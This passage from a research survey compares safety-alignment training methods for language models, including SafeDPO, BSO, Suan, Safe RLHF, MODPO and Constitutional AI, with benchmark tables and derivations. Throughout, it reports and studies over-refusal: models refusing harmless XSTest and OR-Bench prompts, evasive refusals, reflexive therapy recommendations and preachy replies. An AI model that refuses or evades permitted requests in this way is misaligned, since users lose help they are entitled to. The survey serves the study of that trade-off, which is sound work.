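| Method | Safe, by Beaver cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Safe on XSTest's unsafe prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 45.49% | 53.01% | – | – |
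| DPO on helpfulness | 37.59% | 43.36% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 49.75% | 58.65% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 75.69% | 83.83% | 81.5% | 4% |
| SACPO | 89.60% | 96.12% | 86% | 2.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 88.97% | 96.62% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.87% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% |

In the third row, developers delete every pair with an unsafe winner instead of swapping any. The model becomes only slightly safer than the baseline, so most of SafeDPO's gain comes from teaching the model to prefer the safe response in mixed pairs.

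On XSTest, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe responses than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless requests. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict constraint, which makes the model cautious in borderline cases. They report XSTest results only for their default margin, so it isn't clear how much a smaller one would help.

Human judges saw much less difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues took 100 questions from the dataset's test set, generated two responses per question with each model, and had five annotators label them. The share of safe labels was 0.943 for SafeDPO, 0.932 for Safe RLHF and 0.43 for the supervised baseline. The helpfulness figures were 0.499, 0.497 and 0.868. Annotators were told to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, which partly explains the baseline's high score. Because SafeDPO and Safe RLHF scored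 so similarly, simplicity and speed are stronger reasons to choose SafeDPO than the quality of its responses.

The same paper has direct evidence of the circularity problem with the Beaver scorers. Kim and colleagues first scored the models with the version 1 Beaver scorers, which closely resemble those Safe RLHF trained against. Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.35. With the unified Beaver scorers, SafeDPO scored 4.61 and Safe RLHF scored 4.23.

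### BSO and the justification of the margin

In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic, added to the loss rather than derived from the objective. Their method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), first subtracts a finite penalty K from the reward of every unsafe response. The adjusted rewards determine the ratio between the probabilities the best model would give any two responses, and BSO trains the model to match that ratio. One way of measuring the mismatch gives exactly SafeDPO's loss with K in place of Δ, so the margin can be interpreted as the penalty for an unsafe response.

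The objection fairly describes how Kim and colleagues presented the margin. They introduced it to strengthen the training signal, then proved that it does not harm the optimum. However, the BSO derivation applies to the original pairs, before swapping. In that setting, K does affect the best model, and only an infinite K would rule out unsafe responses entirely.

Very large penalties make training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues keep K finite and also swap and drop pairs, as SafeDPO does. After the swap, the safe response wins every mixed pair, and the loss keeps falling as m grows, whatever K is. K then affects only how strongly the loss pushes m upward, as Kim and colleagues say of Δ. The derivation explains where the form of the margin comes from, but Kim and colleagues' argument better fits the algorithm that both teams run.

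BSO's practical novelty is a loss that puts more weight on mixed pairs. A pair's gradient weight can't exceed 1 in SafeDPO, but it has no upper limit in BSO's default version. With the main settings, BSO's formula gives a mixed pair an initial weight of about 10¹⁵, so training must depend heavily on the cap on the size of each update.

Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and report that it combined helpfulness and safety better than SafeDPO, SACPO or Safe RLHF on both. They measured this with the unified Beaver scorers and, for Llama, with DeepSeek-V4 as a second judge. They did not test over-refusal, the area where SafeDPO most needs improvement.

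### Suan and the cost in over-refusal and quality

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested for that problem on eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. They taught each model to follow instructions, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their DPO baseline used pairs built from the dataset's safety labels. They also included IPO, a DPO variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever-larger one.

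Their own method, Suan, addresses two weaknesses of DPO. The first is that DPO looks only at how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it pushes just as hard on pairs that the model already gets right. The second is that DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses. If the better response becomes half as likely and the worse one a hundredth as likely, the loss improves even though the model is now less likely to give the better response. Suan's loss is

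−log σ(ln P(better) − ln P(worse) + τ) + β · [D(better) + D(worse)]

where D = ln cosh(½ · ln(P/P_ref)). The first part uses the model's own probabilities, without comparing them to the reference model. The second penalizes a change in either response's probability, whether up or down.

Suppose the reference model makes the better response e⁵ (about 150) times as likely as the worse one. At the start of training, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5. If the worse response is unsafe, SafeDPO with a margin of 2 gives the pair a weight of 0.88. Suan with τ = 1 gives it a weight of about 0.002. Suan has no cost limit or λ, so any balance between safety and helpfulness has to come from the choice of pairs and from keeping the model close to the reference model.

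The table shows averages over the eight models, calculated from the per-model results. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and OR-Bench is a second test of over-refusal. Another language model rated the quality of responses to ordinary requests.

| Method | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
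| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Suan refuses far fewer harmless requests than DPO or SafeDPO, but it gives more than twice as many harmful responses as they do. The abstract's claim of "superior safety alignment" is therefore true only of the overall balance. Suan improves most clearly on IPO, which has similar over-refusal and quality but gives more than twice as many harmful responses.

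Two independent teams have now found that SafeDPO over-refuses. Cherednichenko and Klypa measured over-refusal rates of 15.6% to 20.1% on XSTest, somewhat higher than Kim and colleagues' 12.4%. Plain DPO refused even more often on average, so SafeDPO's margin can't be the only cause.

The loss of quality is less certain. SafeDPO scored 4.03 on Qwen3 but only 2.13 on Gemma 2, below the 2.81 that Gemma 2 scored before it was trained to follow instructions. This looks more like failed training than excessive caution. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small adapters added to compressed models, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, while Kim and colleagues used 0.000001. Adapters usually tolerate higher rates, but the difference is large enough that SafeDPO might have done better with other settings. Cherednichenko and Klypa also chose Suan's settings using some of the benchmarks on which they then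 compared the methods, which gave Suan an advantage.

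## Weighing several objectives, and whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Anthropic published a method in April 2022, a year and a half before Safe RLHF. Like Suan, the method had no limit on harm and relied on its training data to balance safety and helpfulness.

### Anthropic's blended score

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a chat assistant with a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the separate harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged each pair on only one quality, unlike the Peking University annotators, who later judged each pair on both. The reward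 model therefore had to learn from the conversation which standard applied.

Bai and colleagues found a clear tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on data for one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture fixed this, and an uneven mixture hurt larger models less. Raising the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. The conflict also seems fairly specific to these two qualities, since adding data on the quality of summaries did not hurt the performance of large reward models.

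Those figures are for the scorers, but the assistants had a related problem. Early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reply such as "I can't answer that" got a very good harmlessness score and was easy to learn. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response, so the data also contained little about how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

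When a single score blends helpfulness and harmlessness, the balance between them depends on the proportions of data and prompts. A developer can't state that balance as a number, and changing it means retraining the reward model or changing the prompts.

### Weighted sums and constraints

A developer who keeps the scores separate can add them up with chosen weights, as in reward shaping, or set a limit on one of them, as in Safe RLHF. The two approaches often produce the same model.

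Suppose that a model maximizes J − λ · c, where J is its average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and c is its average cost. Suppose also that c is exactly at the limit. For any other model, with values J′ and c′,

J′ − λ · c′ ≤ J − λ · c, and so J′ ≤ J − λ · (c − c′)

If the other model meets the limit, c′ is no greater than c, so J′ is no greater than J. The best model for the weighted sum is therefore also the best under the constraint.

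It remains to show that a suitable weight exists for a given limit. In their paper on LARA, Chittepu and colleagues assume that training can assign any probabilities to the reference model's possible responses, and that some model has an average cost strictly below the limit. Under these conditions strong duality holds, meaning that the constrained problem and the problem of finding the right weight have the same best value. The best constrained model is then also the best model for

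reward − λ* · cost

where λ* is the right weight. If the limit makes no difference, λ* is zero. Otherwise it acts as a price, and shows roughly how much J would improve if the developer relaxed the limit by one unit.

Real networks can't produce every set of probabilities, so the match can fail. As an illustration, suppose that a developer can choose among only three models:

| Model | J | Average cost |
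|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

With a cost limit of 5, B is the best model allowed, but no weight selects it, because A beats B whenever λ is below 1.2 and C beats B whenever λ is above 0.4. If the developer could answer half of the prompts with A and half with C, the average reward would be 6 at a cost of 5, which is better than B, ignoring the drift penalty. The mismatch disappears when such mixtures are available.

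Safe RLHF wouldn't reliably find B either. It also optimizes a weighted sum at every step, so its λ would tend to move back and forth around 0.8, where A and C tie. It therefore doesn't reach models that every fixed weight would miss. Its advantage over fixed weights is that it finds the weight, which is useful because the right weight can change whenever the developer changes the scorers or the starting model.

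Kim and colleagues prove, as a step toward SafeDPO, that a fixed weight can even come close to enforcing the per-response constraint if the developer applies it to the number of unsafe responses instead of their average cost. Suppose rewards range from −5 to 5, β is 0.1, and the reference model answers every prompt safely at least 1% of the time. By their formula, subtracting about 11.2 from the reward of each unsafe response is enough to keep the best model's chance of an unsafe response at or below 0.1% on every prompt.

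### Letting users choose the weights

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, which appeared in October 2023, the same month as Safe RLHF. MODPO extends DPO to a weighted sum of objectives, with no cost limit or Lagrange multiplier, to produce a range of models for groups with different priorities. Its safety experiments used about 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a Peking University dataset whose separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness supplied the two objectives.

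MODPO first trains a scorer, H, on the harmlessness rankings. The developer then picks a weight w for helpfulness, between 0 and 1, and trains the language model on the helpfulness rankings with

loss = −log σ([m − (1 − w) · (H(better) − H(worse))] / w)

Here m is the same quantity as in DPO, and "better" means more helpful. When w = 1, this is ordinary DPO. When w is lower, the extra term corrects for how much less harmless the more helpful response is.

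In the serial-killer example, suppose the plan scores 2 points higher than the refusal for helpfulness and 4 points lower for harmlessness. With equal weights, m = 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the best model shifts probability toward the refusal. At w = 0.8, m = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it shifts probability toward the plan. A weighted sum does not rule out such a setting. This matters little when the objectives are brevity and detail, for example, but much more when the harm falls on someone other than the user who chose the weights.

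Each value of w requires its own language model, although the models can all share one harmlessness scorer. Zhou and colleagues report that their method performs at least as well as reinforcement learning with weighted rewards and uses about a third of the computation.

Later methods chose the weights differently. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that gives a response many scores and uses a small network to weight them according to the prompt. The network learns the weights from data, so nobody has to specify them. ArmoRM takes little compute to build because the scores come from one linear layer on top of an existing reward model. The released version has 19 scores, and *reward-lens* (2026) used it to study how reward models form preferences internally.

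*PARM* (2025) lets users set the weights when the language model generates text. A single reward model takes the weights as input and scores each possible next token. These scores steer the language model's output without changing the model, so users can change the balance without the new training run that MODPO would need. PARM builds on GenARM, an earlier method for steering text with token-level rewards. Neither ArmoRM nor PARM sets a limit on harm, so they share with Safe RLHF only the broader idea of keeping the scores separate.

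### Three claims about conflict

All of these methods assume that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict to some degree. Dai and colleagues make the stronger claim that they conflict in most scenarios. This could mean any of three things, and the evidence is different for each: that the most compliant answer to a harmful request is unsafe, that training for one quality lowers the other, or that safer models refuse more harmless requests.

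The claim about compliant answers is true almost by definition if helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Ji and colleagues define it that way in the BeaverTails paper, and say that detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would count as both helpful and extremely harmful. Anthropic's worse-than-chance result fits this. But the claim applies only to harmful requests, and has no bearing on how well a safe model can handle harmless ones, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

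The claim about training holds more clearly in one direction. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, DPO on helpfulness rankings alone made the model less safe than the supervised baseline, but DPO on harmlessness rankings alone didn't make it less helpful. The harmlessness-trained model scored 0.52 for helpfulness, compared with 0 for the baseline and 10 for the helpfulness-trained model, so it missed nearly all of the gain that training on helpfulness produced.

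Whether helpfulness and harmlessness appear to conflict also depends on the starting model. A weak model such as Alpaca-7B has room to improve in both, as it did under Safe RLHF. The trade-off appears when a developer compares well-trained models that were trained with different weights on the two objectives. In the reward-shaping test, extreme weights improved one quality and worsened the other. Gains in both qualities over a weak baseline therefore do not rule out a real conflict in better-trained models.

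The claim about refusals has weaker support, because models that are equally safe can differ in how often they over-refuse. On XSTest, SACPO's weight-averaged variant was exactly as safe as Safe RLHF but refused 3 harmless prompts while Safe RLHF refused 8, a difference that could be chance. In the September 2026 comparison by Cherednichenko and Klypa, DPO refused more harmless requests than SafeDPO, which was about as safe. Still, the safest methods in that comparison also over-refused the most, as did the safest model in Kim and colleagues' tests.

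These were all research models with at most 12 billion parameters, trained on the Peking University data. Cherednichenko and Klypa note that developers of proprietary systems disclose little about their methods and trade-offs, so it is hard to tell whether the pattern holds for the models most people use.

### Why Safe RLHF gained helpfulness in one study and lost it in another

Human judges rated Beaver-v3 far more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but annotators in the SafeDPO study rated Safe RLHF much less helpful than the supervised baseline. Kim and colleagues had already fine-tuned that baseline, also Alpaca-7B, on the Peking University data. They also trained their own Safe RLHF model, without the repeated rounds of new data that produced Beaver-v3.

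The annotation format also differed. Dai and colleagues asked people which of two responses was more helpful, so a clear, well-explained refusal could beat a clumsy answer. Kim and colleagues' annotators labeled each response as helpful or not. The prompts probably explain less of the difference, because Kim and colleagues' test questions also include many harmful requests, as do the prompts Dai and colleagues used, which were written for their 14 harm categories, taken from public datasets or drawn from their own attacks.

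The definition of helpfulness seems to matter most. Kim and colleagues give the example of a frustrated pet owner who asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. They told annotators to label an answer with methods of abuse as helpful but harmful, and one with advice on coping with frustration as harmless but unhelpful. Other judges ranked the same three models the other way round:

| Judge of helpfulness | Supervised baseline | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
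|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators (share of responses labeled helpful) | 86.8% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4 (0 to 10) | 4.25 | 7.68 | 8.14 |
| Beaver reward model (baseline = 0) | 0 | 4.23 | 4.61 |

Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 often judged harmful responses unhelpful even when they answered the question directly. They say that the Peking University annotators also often labeled responses like the coping advice as helpful. This is surprising because the written definition in BeaverTails treats helpfulness as independent of harm. Perhaps annotators departed from the definition, or perhaps they thought advice on frustration met a real need, unlike a methamphetamine recipe. The Beaver reward model learned from those labels, and its preference for the safer models fits Kim and colleagues' account.

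Harmful answers that did what the user asked can account for the baseline's entire lead in helpfulness. Annotators labeled 57% of the baseline's responses unsafe, so at most 43% were both safe and helpful. For Safe RLHF, they labeled 49.7% of responses helpful and 6.8% unsafe, so at least 42.9% were both safe and helpful. Safe RLHF thus gave about as many safe and helpful responses as the baseline, and possibly more.

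### How much of the conflict is avoidable

A model can decline a harmful request and still be useful by explaining the problem or offering something safer. In 2023, Ji and colleagues argued that an ideal assistant would guide the user in this way instead of simply abstaining. Anthropic had already tried to train for this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where a model criticized and revised its own responses according to a short list of written principles. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model first recommended an app. It then revised its response to decline and explain that hacking in would invade the neighbor's privacy.

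The team trained a new model on such revisions. A language model then used the principles again to judge which response in each pair was less harmful. The team combined these labels with human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human labels for both. Anthropic (2023) described this as a "win-win situation".

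Part of the improvement reflects a change in the test. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which they hadn't done in the earlier study. The instruction applied to every model, but it put the older assistant at a disadvantage because that assistant had learned from data that rewarded evasion. This supports the idea that some of the original conflict came from the way Anthropic had collected its data. Some conflict remained, however. Successive revisions raised harmlessness scores but lowered scores from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and too much training produced preachy responses that told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

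OpenAI applied a similar idea to its deployed models in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit both for doing what the user asked and for indirect help, such as a safe alternative. On dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad purposes, GPT-5 was safer than the earlier o3, and its remaining failures were less severe. It was also substantially more helpful. GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much that training contributed, but OpenAI also reports gains from controlled experiments. These results are the best evidence here that a deployed model can become safer without becoming less useful, although they don't measure over-refusal separately.

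*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, and introduces a method that improves the content of refusals without changing the decision to refuse. This makes justified refusals more useful, but does little for people whose harmless requests are wrongly refused.

Over-refusal on tests like XSTest is mostly avoidable in principle. For example, a question about killing someone in a video game mentions the game, so a better model can recognize that the question is harmless. Anthropic's finding that larger reward models handle both helpfulness and harmlessness data better gives some reason to expect progress.

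Ambiguous requests are harder because the user's intent may not be clear from the prompt. If someone asks how a character in a novel could pick a lock, a detailed answer would help both a novelist and a burglar, and no model could tell from the prompt which of them had asked. Leaving out the working details makes the answer safer but less useful to the novelist. Under OpenAI's approach, the answer loses some of this usefulness, since partial answers leave out anything a user could act on to cause harm. Under the stricter labeling rule behind CS-RLHF, the detailed answer would count as unsafe even for the novelist.
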